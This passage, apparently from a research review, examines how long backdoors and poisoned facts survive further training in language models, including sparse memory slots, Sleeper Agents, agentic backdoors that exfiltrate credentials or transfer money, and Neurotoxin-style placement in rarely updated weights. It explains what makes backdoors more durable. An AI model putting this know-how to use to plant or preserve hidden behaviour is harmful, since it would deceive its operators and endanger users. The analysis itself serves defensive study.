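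Comparing p with u is complicated because training works in batches, while users send requests one at a time. Everett and Paquette give the chance that a batch of B examples contains at least one relevant example as 1 − (1 − f)ᴮ, where f is the share of relevant examples. If one example in a thousand concerns the drug, about 6 percent of mixed batches of 64 will include it. But the other 63 examples dilute its gradient, so d is smaller. In their model, these effects cancel for plain gradient descent, so the time needed depends on f, not on the batch size. In sparse memory finetuning, a mixed batch may also be less likely to select the slot, because slots used by the other examples can fill the top t. Lin and colleagues avoided this by giving each batch a single subject.

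### How the optimizer reaches unread slots

The half-life is based on the assumption that a slot with no gradient does not change. This is true of plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but many developers train language models with AdamW. AdamW also keeps a running average of past gradients (momentum), divides each step by the square root of a running average of squared gradients (adaptive step size), and shrinks every weight slightly at every step (weight decay).

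Gupta and colleagues trained with AdamW and set the gradients of unselected slots to zero, describing those slots as frozen for the step. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* also argues that zeroing the gradients keeps unused slots unchanged. This is true for the plain gradient step whose formula the paper gives, but not for AdamW. According to the *SparseAdam* documentation in PyTorch, a widely used training library, PyTorch's optimizers skip a parameter that has no gradient but still take a step when the gradient is zero. The unselected slots could therefore keep changing.

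Momentum keeps moving an unread slot for only a short time after a write. Everett and Paquette write the update as m ← βm + (1 − β)g, followed by θ ← θ − ηm. With β = 0.9, a slot that receives a single gradient g moves by 0.1ηg at once, then by 0.09ηg, 0.081ηg and so on, for a total of ηg. Ninety percent of this movement comes after the batch that caused it, and the movement is nearly complete within 50 steps. A harmful write could keep getting stronger for a few dozen steps while the model trains on unrelated data, such as football results. The total movement is the same as without momentum, so the effect on the half-life is small.

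*Adaptive step sizes* have a larger effect, and it works against rarely read slots. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) studied image classifiers in which only the most active units respond to each input. Adam kept updating inactive units, though these updates were five to ten times smaller than those of active units. The bigger problem came when an inactive unit became active again. In a toy test with a gradient of 0.2, the first step after a long inactive period was five times the size of the gradient with Adam and fifty times with RMSProp, a related optimizer.

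The paper's explanation is that the denominator stays large for too long, but a large denominator would make the step smaller. The formula suggests the opposite. During a long period without gradients, the average of squared gradients decays almost to zero. A new gradient g then gives a numerator of (1 − β₁)g and a denominator of √(1 − β₂)·|g|. With the paper's settings of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the ratio is 1 whatever the size of g, which is five times 0.2.

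With PyTorch's default of β₂ = 0.999, the ratio is 3.2. Momentum then keeps moving the slot's value, and each number in it shifts by about 32 times the learning rate in total. If a slot receives the same gradient at every step, each gradient shifts each number by only one times the learning rate.

A rarely read slot therefore changes more each time an update reaches it. If erosion is proportional to the size of this change, and d is 0.05 for the slot with p = 0.1, then d is about 0.36 for the slot with p = 0.0001. The rare slot's half-life falls from 277,000 steps to about 39,000, which is 140 times the common slot's half-life instead of 1,000 times.

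Weight decay shrinks the weights in every slot of the table, whether or not the slot is read. In *How to set AdamW's weight decay* (Wang and Aitchison, 2024), the update multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ before adding the new step, where λ is the weight-decay setting. An unread slot therefore has a half-life of ln 2/(ηλ), which doesn't depend on p. *Straight to Zero* (2025) gives 0.1 as the typical λ in language-model training. At a constant learning rate of 0.0005, the rate Gupta and colleagues list for their sparse runs, the half-life is about 13,900 steps.

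The rates of ordinary updates and weight decay add, so the half-life under both is ln 2/(pqd + ηλ). For the slot with p = 0.0001 and d = 0.05, this is 13,200 steps, compared with 277,000 without weight decay. Weight decay can therefore limit how long isolation protects a write, but the limit depends heavily on the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.000005, which Lin and colleagues used for full finetuning, weight decay alone would take 1.4 million steps to halve a slot's value.

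How much an earlier update still contributes depends on the product of all the later shrink factors. Learning rates usually change during training, so the rate at one moment doesn't show this contribution, as *Straight to Zero* points out. Gupta and colleagues used a cosine schedule over 11,250 steps and don't list their weight decay, λ. If the schedule ended near zero, an unread slot would have kept about 75 percent of its value with λ = 0.1 and 97 percent with λ = 0.01. Weight decay is also a poor way to remove a harmful write, because it shrinks useful facts in other unread slots just as fast.

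Lin and colleagues first used AdamW for every method, then realized that its momentum, adaptive steps and weight decay can interact with sparsity in unexpected ways. Switching sparse memory finetuning to SGD reduced forgetting further. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* also found that SGD worked best for continual learning. By the same reasoning, SGD should preserve a harmful write better, though neither study tested harmful writes.

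SparseAdam updates a parameter and its running averages only when the gradient is non-zero. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) used it to prevent stale momentum in sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into separate features. SparseAdam stops unread slots from drifting but preserves their old momentum. If a slot's momentum still pointed toward the wrong dose when harmful training ended, the next update would start from 90 percent of that momentum, even thousands of steps later. The first correction to reach the slot could then strengthen the harmful write.

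### When the write and the behavior part ways

So far the calculation has treated the stored vectors and the model's behavior as one thing. They can come apart in both directions.

| | Harmful behavior still appears | Harmful behavior no longer appears |
|---|---|---|
| **Write intact** | The write works as before | Other parameters mask it, or prompts no longer read its slots |
| **Write overwritten** | Other parameters have also learned the behavior | Later training erased it |

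Prompts can stop reading a slot when training changes the layers below the slot's memory layer. This can't happen in the main model of Lin and colleagues, because everything below its single memory layer is frozen. Gupta and colleagues put memory in layers 6, 12 and 18. Training a value in layer 6 changes the input to layers 12 and 18, which can change which slots a prompt reads there, even though all the keys are frozen. Training the backbone as well can change which slots a prompt reads in every memory layer.

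Only the k best-matching slots contribute to the output, so a small change in the query can drop a slot. A harmful write in that slot would then remain intact but stop affecting the output, and another small change in the query could restore its effect. A write spread over hundreds of slots would be less sensitive to these changes, because it would lose only a few slots at a time.

Some memory layers have a trainable scale that all their writes share, as in some of the runs by Gupta and colleagues. Training on a batch about football can change that scale, which strengthens or weakens the wrong dose even if the batch reads none of the slots that store it.

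Masking can fail in a similar way. Suppose the harmful write adds 4 points to the model's score for the wrong dose relative to the right one, and a correction stored in other slots subtracts 6. The model now gives the right dose by a margin of 2. If later training erodes the correction to less than 4 points while the harmful write stays intact, the wrong answer returns without any new training on it. If the correction has a half-life of 277 steps, this takes about 160 steps. A correction may therefore not last if it sits in busier slots than the harmful write.

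The calculation also assumed that a write the model uses often is often exposed to training, but the selection rule can prevent this. Training never selects a slot with a TF-IDF score of zero, such as the punctuation slot, as long as enough slots have positive scores to fill the top t. In that case q is zero, so the half-life under SGD is infinite even if every batch reads the slot.

The scoring rule wouldn't put a new fact in a slot that the model uses often, but earlier training might have. Before their sparse runs, Gupta and colleagues trained the memory layers on 50,000 assistant responses without selecting slots, and a poisoned response among them could have changed the slots that the model uses most. Earlier training could also have left a harmful tendency in the backbone. A broad tendency to give callous advice would show in ordinary use, and ordinary training would erode or reinforce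 it if the weights that hold it were trainable. But sparse finetuning freezes the backbone, so those weights get no gradient, and later training can only mask the tendency.

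## How long harmful behavior lasts when shared weights keep training

Judging whether a memory slot or separate adapter makes a harmful behavior more durable requires knowing how long the same behavior lasts in shared weights. Several experiments have measured this baseline, usually by planting a backdoor, training the model further and counting how often the trigger still works.

### *Sleeper Agents* and later results

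In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), the best-known early study, Hubinger and colleagues finetuned one of Anthropic's Claude models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors survived supervised finetuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training meant to remove unsafe behavior. In some cases, adversarial training made the model better at recognizing its trigger, which hid the behavior instead of removing it.

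Later work found that backdoors are often less durable than this. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues poisoned 0.1 percent of the pretraining data and found that three of four kinds of attack measurably persisted through the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. The pretraining backdoors in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) did not survive that stage. Souly and colleagues note that *Sleeper Agents* used larger models, reinforcement learning and hidden reasoning, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

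Backdoors planted by finetuning also fade. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) planted an ordinary backdoor in a sentiment classifier. Training on clean data for the same task lowered attack success from 100 to 70 percent. Over several rounds of finetuning, representative attacks lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness.

### Coding agents after harmless training

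Companies commonly build a coding agent by taking somebody else's model and training it further. Zhan and colleagues studied this practice by planting a backdoor in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. When a certain comment appeared in the code, the agent sent a credentials file to an outside server. They then trained each model for 3,000 updates on 5,000 harmless records of agents solving software problems, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for solving other problems.

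| Model | Attack success before later training (%) | After 3,000 supervised updates (%) | After 150 steps of reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7B | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30B | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Each figure is a count out of 100 triggered prompts, so a one-point change is not evidence of a real difference. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 7B model's 20 percent runs from about 13 to 29 percent. On a second set of prompts, where the trigger appeared as early as possible in the agent's task, attack success in the 30B model rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning. That rise could also be chance, and Zhan and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

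Reinforcement learning seems not to have affected the backdoors, but this was a weak test. Its learning rate was at most a hundredth of the rate in the supervised stage, and it ran for a twentieth as many steps, so the learning rate summed over all steps was at least 2,000 times larger in the supervised stage. Reinforcement learning also barely improved the skill it was meant to train. The 7B model went from solving 20 of 300 benchmark tasks to solving 27, the 3B model didn't improve, and the 30B model got slightly worse. A longer run or a higher learning rate might well erode a backdoor.

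The supervised training became less effective as it went on. Another 3,100 updates on the same records lowered attack success in the 7B model only from 20 to 17 percent. At the earlier average rate of decline, attack success would have fallen to about 4 percent.

Zhan and colleagues then continued training in two ways from a point near the end of that run. Attack success stayed at 16 percent after 800 more updates on the same records, but fell to 2 percent after 3,100 updates on 4,871 new records. A likely reason is that the model had already trained on the old records many times and fitted them well, so they produced only small gradients. The new records also came from agents that had failed at their tasks, and the two runs differed in length, so novelty may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that keeps learning from new data after release may lose a backdoor faster than one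 that keeps training on a fixed set.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the data for planting the backdoor, testing it and training the model afterwards partly overlapped. Attack success after the supervised stage was 40 percent in the 7B model and 49 percent in the 3B model, compared with 20 and 8 percent in the main runs. The training procedure was the same, and the planting data and the later training data shared only two complete records, though they may have shared more of the underlying tasks. Seemingly minor differences in setup can therefore shift the baseline by a factor of two to six.

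### Initial strength and gradient compatibility

Zhan and colleagues also looked for properties of a backdoored model that predict how much of the backdoor will survive. The inner-product rule suggested two. With L_h for the loss on the harmful behavior, and G_h and G_b for the harmful and harmless gradients, they are

- strength: S = −log(L_h + ε), where ε is a very small constant;
- gradient compatibility: C = G_h·G_b / ‖G_h‖.

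Strength is high when the model is almost certain to produce the harmful behavior. Compatibility measures how far the harmless gradient points along the harmful one, so a positive value predicts that harmless training will reinforce the harmful behavior.

To test this, Zhan and colleagues made variants of one backdoored model, measured the strength (S) and compatibility (C) of each, and gave every variant the same harmless training at least twice. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest kept 23 percent attack success and the strongest up to 95 percent. Among variants with nearly equal strength, attack success generally rose with compatibility, though not at every step. These runs used the earlier, overlapping data. The researchers caution that they could hold each property only roughly constant while varying the other, so the results don't fully separate the two effects.

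The main 7B backdoor had S = 10.9. With a natural logarithm, that is a loss of about 0.00002, or roughly a 0.002 percent chance of doing anything other than the harmful action. A variant with S = 14.5 has a loss of about 0.0000005. Attack success right after planting would be close to 100 percent for both, so that measure would barely distinguish them, but the sweep suggests that the second would last considerably longer.

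The three main models fit the pattern. The 7B backdoor was the strongest, had the least negative compatibility and survived best. But three models is a small sample, and gradients are hard to compare between models of different sizes.

An attacker can also design a backdoor to last longer. In the 7B model, attack success after supervised training was 74 percent with one such method and 20 percent with the ordinary backdoor.

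For the sentiment backdoor that fell to 70 percent, Cui and colleagues report a cosine similarity of 0.20 between the harmful and clean gradients. They measured these gradients with respect to the token vectors in the model's last layer, while the rule concerns gradients with respect to the weights. The rule would predict reinforcement if the similarity between the weight gradients were positive, but they don't report that similarity, so the backdoor's decline doesn't test the rule.

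### Backdoors from pretraining

A backdoor planted in pretraining has to survive much more training, and more kinds of training. Souly and colleagues trained Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, to switch from English to German after a trigger. Attack success reached nearly 100 percent with each of the three mixtures of poisoned and clean data they used. They then continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps.

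Attack success declined slowly in all three cases, but at different rates. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but had a higher success rate after 3,000 steps. Any single measure of lifespan would hide this change in ranking.

In another run, they planted the backdoor with only five batches near the end of pretraining. Clean training then lowered attack success roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so it fell about as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. This curve could arise if the behavior is spread over many weights with very different half-lives, with training changing the frequently used weights quickly and the rarely used ones later. If so, even an ordinary model isolates part of what it learns. This is speculation, and the very low learning rate at the end of pretraining may also have slowed the decline.

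The clearest evidence that harmful behavior can survive further training comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were poisoned, and then trained them on clean data to act as command-line agents. In the 4B model, the backdoor fired on 92.0 percent of triggered prompts after supervised finetuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning.

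These figures aren't comparable with those for the coding agents because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted it as a success if the backdoor fired at least once. A backdoor that fires on 8 percent of independent attempts would fire at least once in 32 attempts 93 percent of the time. So the 92.7 percent could correspond to a rate per attempt as low as 8 percent, about what remained in the 3B and 30B coding agents. This measure suits an attacker who needs to succeed only once, but it can make a weak backdoor look nearly intact.

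A decline also can't be measured from a starting level of 100 percent, because attack success was low straight after pretraining. The model hadn't yet learned the format of an agent's conversations, and supervised finetuning then raised attack success. Clean preference training and reinforcement learning did almost nothing to weaken the backdoor afterwards.

The result also depended heavily on the trigger and the style of document used to plant the behavior. The 92.7 percent figure is for a trigger that can occur naturally in the user's own request. With a rare string of characters hidden in unrelated text, the figure was 10.5 percent. When Hu and colleagues kept the natural trigger but taught the same association through a different style of document, the figure was 3.2 percent.

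Persistence does not consistently increase with model size. In the runs with the natural trigger, the final figure rose from 13.1 percent at 0.6B to 51.9 percent at 1.7B and 92.7 percent at 4B. *Sleeper Agents* also found more persistence in larger models. But among the coding agents, the 30B model kept no more of its backdoor than the 3B model did. The 30B model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token, so it may not count as ten times larger for this comparison.

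### Planting a second backdoor

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, studied later training that resembles the harmful write much more closely. A company that suspects a hidden backdoor but doesn't know its trigger could plant a second backdoor and then train that one away, hoping this would also remove the hidden one. This is a borderline case of later training because it is meant to remove hidden backdoors but uses no information about the one in question.

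The experiments used Qwen3-8B, an open model, as an agent that calls tools for email, banking and similar tasks. Each experiment had two backdoors, with different triggers and different harmful actions. The triggers included the user's location, network address and language, and the actions included deleting files and transferring money.

The second backdoor failed to install in 15 of the 115 experiments. In the other 100, the original backdoor had one of four outcomes:

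- in 56, the second backdoor erased it, at least by the behavioral test (attack success below 5 percent);
- in 19, it was "rerouted", meaning that the model still announced the old trigger but no longer took the old action;
- in 10, it partly survived;
- in 15, it persisted, with attack success of at least 50 percent.

The reported erasure rate of about 56 percent covers only the 100 experiments in which the second backdoor worked. In the 19 cases of rerouting, the old trigger set off the new action at least half the time in only 8. In most of the other 11, the model mainly continued to announce the trigger.

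The type of trigger made the clearest difference. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the original backdoor never persisted. Huang and colleagues trained the model to announce every trigger of a type with the same phrase, and they think the second backdoor overwrote the link between that phrase and the old action. This fits the idea that overlap causes interference, but the shared phrase was part of their design, and a real attacker's backdoor might have no such overlap with the defender's.

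Persistence also depended on the examples used to teach the backdoor. Huang and colleagues took five backdoors that had persisted strongly and taught them again, using example conversations from a different model. Attack success was initially 100 percent with both sets of examples. But with the new examples, a second backdoor erased four of the five originals. Those four had survived it with attack success of 54 to 77 percent when taught with the first set.

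Next, they trained the second backdoor away with examples that contained its trigger but showed harmless behavior. This removed almost all of the original backdoors that still worked. The original backdoor's attack success was below 5 percent in 35 of 40 runs, although in some of those runs it had already stopped working before this step.

Backdoors that the model learned together were harder to remove by planting a new one afterward, which erased only 28 of 78 (36 percent). But they tended to disappear together. Huang and colleagues took nine sets of two to four such backdoors and trained away one known member at a time. In 52 of 60 cases (87 percent), attack success for another member of the set also fell below 5 percent.

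A plausible explanation is that backdoors learned together share much of the mechanism that turns a trigger into an override of the user's request, so training against one trigger would also disable the shared part. The exceptions were concentrated in particular triggers. Removing the network-address backdoor did the least to weaken the others, and in one case a backdoor with a French trigger kept its full 100 percent attack success. Still, the results show that a correction can spread widely through shared weights. Much of that benefit might disappear if each backdoor were stored in its own memory slots.

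### Internal traces after the behavior stops

Huang and colleagues examined one cleaned model with the J-lens, which estimates the words the model's internal state promotes at each layer. When they gave the model the original trigger, it behaved normally, and words from the normal answer dominated the final layers. But some words related to the old backdoor were still among the ten most strongly promoted at intermediate layers.

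This suggests that the cleaning masked part of the backdoor instead of erasing all of it. But the same words were prominent when the poisoned model read a harmless network address, which didn't trigger the backdoor, so their presence alone doesn't show that a backdoor can still do harm. A better test would measure how much training it takes to bring the harmful action back.

They also compared the 50,000 weights that the original and second backdoors each changed most, in eight pairs. The average overlap was 1.9 percent when the original persisted, 2.8 percent when it was erased and 4.8 percent when it was rerouted. The isolation hypothesis predicts this order, but the result is only weak evidence for it, because each average covers two or three pairs and one of the erased backdoors had an overlap of just 0.5 percent.

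### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Continued training of shared weights can weaken harmful behavior substantially, but it doesn't do so reliably. One shared-weight run on the 3B model ended with the backdoor still working 49 percent of the time. A backdoor in a memory slot that still worked half the time after 3,000 harmless updates therefore wouldn't by itself show that the slot had protected it. To show that isolation makes harmful behavior last longer, researchers have to compare the same behavior in both kinds of storage while holding several other conditions fixed.

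- *Initial strength.* The two writes should have the same loss on the harmful behavior, not just the same attack success. If the memory layer simply learned the backdoor more firmly, it would last longer even without isolation.
- *Trigger rarity.* The later data should contain the trigger, and text that resembles it, equally often in both runs. A rare trigger protects a write in shared weights to some extent as well, because ordinary batches seldom oppose it directly.
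- *Learning rate.* Gupta and colleagues trained memory slots at 100 times the rate that Lin and colleagues used for full finetuning. Using one rate for both wouldn't be fair either, because it has a different effect on a few hundred slots than on a billion weights. It would be better to choose rates at which both models learn the later material equally well.
- *Amount of later training.* Counting steps isn't enough to match this. One step in the Pythia runs covered about two million tokens, while one update of the coding agents covered eight records.
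- *Content of later training.* Both models should see the same data in the same order, with the same number of repetitions. A thousand updates on football results are a much easier test for a wrong drug dose than a thousand on other medicines, and fresh records may erode more than familiar ones.

The comparison also needs several runs of each method. For the rare-string trigger in the 4B model, Hu and colleagues report an average of 10.5 percent over three random seeds, but one seed gave 20.0 percent. With only one run per method, a researcher could easily find a twofold difference in durability where none exists.

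## Whether rarely updated weights and anti-forgetting methods keep harm longer

The federated-learning study *Neurotoxin* is the closest controlled test of isolation. Zhang and colleagues planted the same backdoors using two attacks. In the ordinary attack, a compromised device could change any weight in the model. In the restricted attack, it avoided the small share of weights that honest devices had changed most in the previous round. The model, the later training and the number of harmful updates were the same in both, so the comparison shows fairly directly how much the choice of weights matters.

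### Keeping a write out of busy weights

In each round, the server merged updates from ten devices. The attacker controlled one of them for at least 40 rounds and then left. Poisoned updates made up about 0.2 to 1 percent of the total.

In a next-word predictor trained on Reddit comments, the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50 percent after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. The restricted backdoor's stayed above 50 percent for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. Across ten language and image tasks, the restriction made backdoors last two to five times as long in most cases. A light restriction was enough, because a few weights receive most of each update. In one image classifier, avoiding 1 percent of the weights made the backdoor last longer.

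The restriction helped most when the trigger was common. The table gives lifespans for one Reddit backdoor with triggers of three different lengths.

| Trigger | Ordinary backdoor (rounds) | Restricted backdoor (rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Three words | 78 | 123 |
| Two words | 54 | 93 |
| One common word | 32 | 122 |

Honest devices overwrote the ordinary backdoor sooner as its trigger got shorter, because a single common word appears in text far more often than a particular three-word phrase. The restricted backdoor lasted about as long with a one-word trigger as with a three-word trigger. The choice of weights seems to have mattered most when the trigger was too common to keep the backdoor from being overwritten.

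Zhang and colleagues measured how sharply the loss on the harmful behavior curves as the weights change. They found less curvature for the restricted backdoor, so moving its weights by a given distance would damage it less. The backdoor may have lasted longer because it is less sensitive to weight changes, because honest devices change its weights less, or both. Only the second explanation is isolation, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

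### Too much restriction, and noise

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of weights that the attacker had to avoid. The restriction extended the backdoor's lifespan only while that share was small. Honest devices often leave a weight unchanged because it has little influence on the model's predictions, which also makes it a poor place to store a new behavior. As the restriction grows, the attacker loses the weights that could most easily produce the harmful output. With a fixed number of rounds, the backdoor then starts out weaker and needs less erosion to fall below the threshold.

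In another test, the server added a little random noise to every weight. The restricted backdoor's lifespan fell from 70 rounds to 41, a 41 percent drop, while the ordinary one's fell from 17 to 13, or 24 percent. Zhang and colleagues explain that honest updates were already disturbing the ordinary backdoor heavily, so the noise added relatively little. The restricted backdoor was in weights that honest updates barely changed, so the same noise greatly increased the disturbance.

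A rough calculation fits this account. If the rate of erosion is one divided by the lifespan, the noise raised the restricted backdoor's rate from 1/70 to 1/41 per round, an increase of about 0.010. Adding the same amount to the ordinary backdoor's rate of 1/17 gives a predicted lifespan of 14.5 rounds, close to the measured 13.

Weight decay has the same uneven effect on a memory table. In the earlier example, it shortens the half-life by about 95 percent for the rarely read slot, but by only 2 percent for the slot read by one batch in ten.

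### How far the federated result carries over to memory slots

The attacker in *Neurotoxin* had to look for rarely updated weights. Sparse memory finetuning steers every new write toward rarely used slots, so the experiment is relevant even to a false fact that nobody planted.

Honest devices kept sending their largest updates to the same frequently updated weights, so the other weights continued to change little. In sparse memory finetuning, however, later writes also go to rarely read slots, so that part of the table keeps changing.

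In another respect, slots allow stronger isolation. A weight that barely changes in an ordinary network usually still takes part in every prediction and receives small gradients, while an unread slot receives none. But the one-word result may not carry over to slots, because a backdoor triggered by a common word only works if it sits in slots the model reads when it sees that word, and the model will read many of the same slots when the word appears in ordinary text.

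The models were also small by current standards. The Reddit predictor used for the figures above was a two-layer recurrent network, and the largest language model in the study had 120 million parameters.

Defenses have improved too. In *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026), the server compares the devices' updates in selected layers before merging them. This kept attack success below 2.1 percent in tests that included *Neurotoxin*. The method works by keeping harmful writes out of the model, so these tests don't measure how long a write lasts once it is there.

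### Weights that stay still because they matter

Weights can also stay nearly unchanged because the model depends on them. Many continual-learning methods try to keep such weights from changing much, so a backdoor stored in them may last longer.

*Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (Guo, Kumar and Tourani, 2024) tested this mainly on image classifiers that learned five or ten tasks in sequence. It used six methods for preventing forgetting. Four limit how the model changes. For instance, elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalizes changes to weights that earlier tasks relied on, and Learning without Forgetting (LwF) trains the model to keep giving the same outputs as before. The other two, known as replay methods, reuse old examples or generated imitations of them.

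Guo and colleagues report that ordinary backdoors planted during the first task failed after two or three further tasks. Their heat maps of a sample image show the model's attention moving from the trigger to the animal in the picture. But their average success rates suggest a slower decline. With LwF, three ordinary backdoors had average attack success of 73 to 75 percent over the five tasks. Even if success was 100 percent after the first task, an overall average of 75 percent implies an average of about 69 percent over the other four.

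They then looked at which parts of the network stayed stable. After a classifier had learned its first task, they picked the 200 neurons that mattered most to that task and another 200 at random. Over the next four tasks, the important neurons' weights moved by 0.05 on average and the random ones' by 0.36. A backdoor stored in the important neurons kept working through all five tasks. When they stored it in random neurons, the loss on triggered images rose sharply from the second task onward. They repeated this comparison with twenty random seeds, so it is fairly good evidence that where an update is stored affects how long it lasts.

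The study by Guo and colleagues is weaker evidence about rarely read slots. They chose the neurons because the first task depended on them, and they trained the model with A-GEM, which stores some old examples and adjusts any update that would raise the loss on them. This tends to protect whatever the old task needs. On this reading, the neurons were stable because the first task needed them, rather than because the model seldom used them.

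Guo and colleagues offer another explanation, which is closer to isolation. They found that the sets of neurons used by any two tasks overlapped by at most 6.4 percent, so training on later tasks would have changed the first task's neurons little. Both explanations may be right. Testing them separately would require neurons that were unimportant to the first task and unused by later ones. The random group doesn't provide these, because later tasks could use any neuron in it.

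Busy slots in a memory layer, such as the hypothetical one for punctuation, correspond to the important neurons. The selection rule never picks these slots for training, so a harmful write already in one would last for much the same reason as a backdoor in those neurons.

Guo and colleagues didn't test methods that add new parameters for each task, which they considered beyond their scope. The closest method they tested was context-dependent gating, which activates a different set of neurons for each task. An attack designed to last succeeded 82 to 94 percent of the time under gating across the image tests, compared with 84 to 95 percent under the other five methods. Using separate neurons didn't visibly help the attack last, but nearly all the success rates were already so high that they had little room to rise.

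The total amount of change in a network was also a poor guide to whether a backdoor persisted. In a small network, the weights moved by 3.93 on average with EWC and by 9.52 with A-GEM. Yet the durable attack succeeded about equally often under methods that limit change and under replay methods (90.6 and 90.7 percent in one architecture). Guo and colleagues had adjusted the attack to compensate for the greater movement under replay, so the result shows that an attacker can get around this movement, not that it is harmless to a backdoor.

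### Harm that later training reinforces

A backdoor may also last because harmless training keeps strengthening it. By the inner-product rule, this happens when the harmful and harmless gradients point in broadly the same direction.

Cui and colleagues designed a backdoor with this property. Its gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.60 with the clean task's gradient, compared with 0.20 for the ordinary backdoor described earlier. The clean training on movie reviews lowered the ordinary backdoor's attack success to 70 percent but left the aligned backdoor's at 100 percent.

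Two backdoors are not enough to establish a relationship, and the earlier cautions about initial strength and how Cui and colleagues measured the gradients also apply. Still, the result is in the same direction as those of the compatibility experiments on coding agents.

Cui and colleagues support it with a bound on the harmful loss. Let c be the cosine similarity between the two gradients, Δ the greatest distance that later training moves the weights, and G a limit on the size of the gradients. With β and υ as positive constants, their bound is

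harmful loss afterwards ≤ harmful loss before + ½βΔ² − υΔGc.

The last term grows with alignment and lowers the bound. Cui and colleagues conclude that with perfect alignment (c = 1), later training leaves the harmful loss no higher than before. That follows from the bound only if the distance Δ is at most 2υG/β. Beyond that, the squared term exceeds the last term, and the bound allows the harmful loss to rise. They don't estimate the constants, so it isn't clear how much training their conclusion covers.

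A later batch can strengthen a write to memory slots only by reading those slots, so isolated slots get little reinforcement. If the slots that hold the wrong dose are idle for a year, nothing corrects or strengthens them during that time.

### Whether anti-forgetting methods preserve the harm

Cui and colleagues claim more broadly that methods for preventing forgetting also make backdoors more persistent. They tested this by training a poisoned 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics and coding in three ways.

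| Later training | Attack success (%) | Sentiment accuracy (%) | Coding accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 67 | 80.8 | 45.8 |
| All weights, with replay of clean sentiment data | 100 | 87.8 | 46.2 |
| Some weights frozen | 100 | 95.0 | 9.8 |

The replay run is the more convincing of the two runs that kept the backdoor intact, because the model learned to code about as well as it did without replay. The frozen model hardly learned to code, and it may have kept its backdoor because so little in it changed. An operator who needs the model to learn new things would not train it this way.

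These three runs all used the aligned backdoor, and the claim doesn't seem to hold for backdoors in general. Cui and colleagues also replayed clean sentiment data when they trained models with less durable backdoors. The attack success rate for one of these fell from 91 to 15 percent in a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 77 to 29 percent in a 1-billion-parameter model. The results plausibly differed because the replayed reviews contained no triggers. They maintained the model's performance on the sentiment task, which helped a backdoor whose gradient was aligned with that task but did little for the others.

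The same methods can also help prevent a model from becoming harmful. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) finetuned a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to refuse harmful requests. The training data consisted of ordinary tasks mixed with 10 percent harmful examples, with no trigger. They then measured how often the model complied with plainly harmful requests.

| Method | Trained on mathematics (%) | Trained on sentiment (%) | Trained on coding (%) |
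|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| Dark Experience Replay | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| A-GEM | 16.6 | 15.0 | 6.8 |

Dark Experience Replay stores old examples together with the scores that the earlier model gave to each possible next word, and trains the new model to reproduce those scores. Here the stored examples came from the safety training and equaled only 5 percent of the new data. In the mathematics run, even 50 stored examples held compliance with harmful requests to 3.5 percent. When the share of harmful data rose to 30 percent, compliance was only 4.8 percent. The method also made the model overcautious. After the mathematics run, it refused 14.4 percent of harmless requests that merely looked harmful, compared with 1.3 percent after plain finetuning.

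LwF worked well with 10 percent harmful data but failed at 20 percent, where the model complied with 55.6 percent of harmful requests. The 10 percent result may be unreliable, because its compliance figures match those for clean data to one decimal place on all three tasks, which would be a strange coincidence in separate runs. EWC was weak even without harmful data. Training on mathematics raised compliance to 44.8 percent under EWC, which is lower than the 66.0 percent under plain finetuning but still unsafe.

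When they work, anti-forgetting methods that penalize changes to old weights generally protect whichever behavior came first. The earlier behavior survived both in Alssum and colleagues' work, where it was safety, and in Cui and colleagues' work, where it was a backdoor. *Data Poisoning Attack Aiming the Vulnerability of Continual Learning* (2022) argues that even these methods leave earlier tasks open to attack, because limited access to old data prevents tracking how well the model still performs on them.

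For replay, the content of the stored examples matters more than the order of events. The less durable backdoors in the study by Cui and colleagues also came first, but faded during replay of clean data. If an operator's buffer contains the forum post with the wrong dose, replay will repeatedly teach the model that dose, wherever the model keeps it, whereas replaying a correct reference text on the drug will repeatedly correct the error.

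Sparse memory finetuning uses background counts to protect only the memory slots that general text uses, which could leave safety training unprotected. Web text contains few refusals of harmful requests, so if a model stored part of its refusal behavior in memory slots, those slots might look nearly unused and later finetuning could overwrite them. Adding conversations with refusals to the background corpus would be a simple precaution. The studies of sparse memory finetuning haven't tested whether this overwriting happens or whether the precaution would prevent it.

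### Directions that later tasks don't cover

*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) gives some idea of what later training must contain to gradually undo harm. It studies attackers who want to reduce a model's overall accuracy. Its main results concern a linear model that learns T tasks in sequence, K of which an attacker poisons. The true relationship between inputs and outputs is the same in every task.

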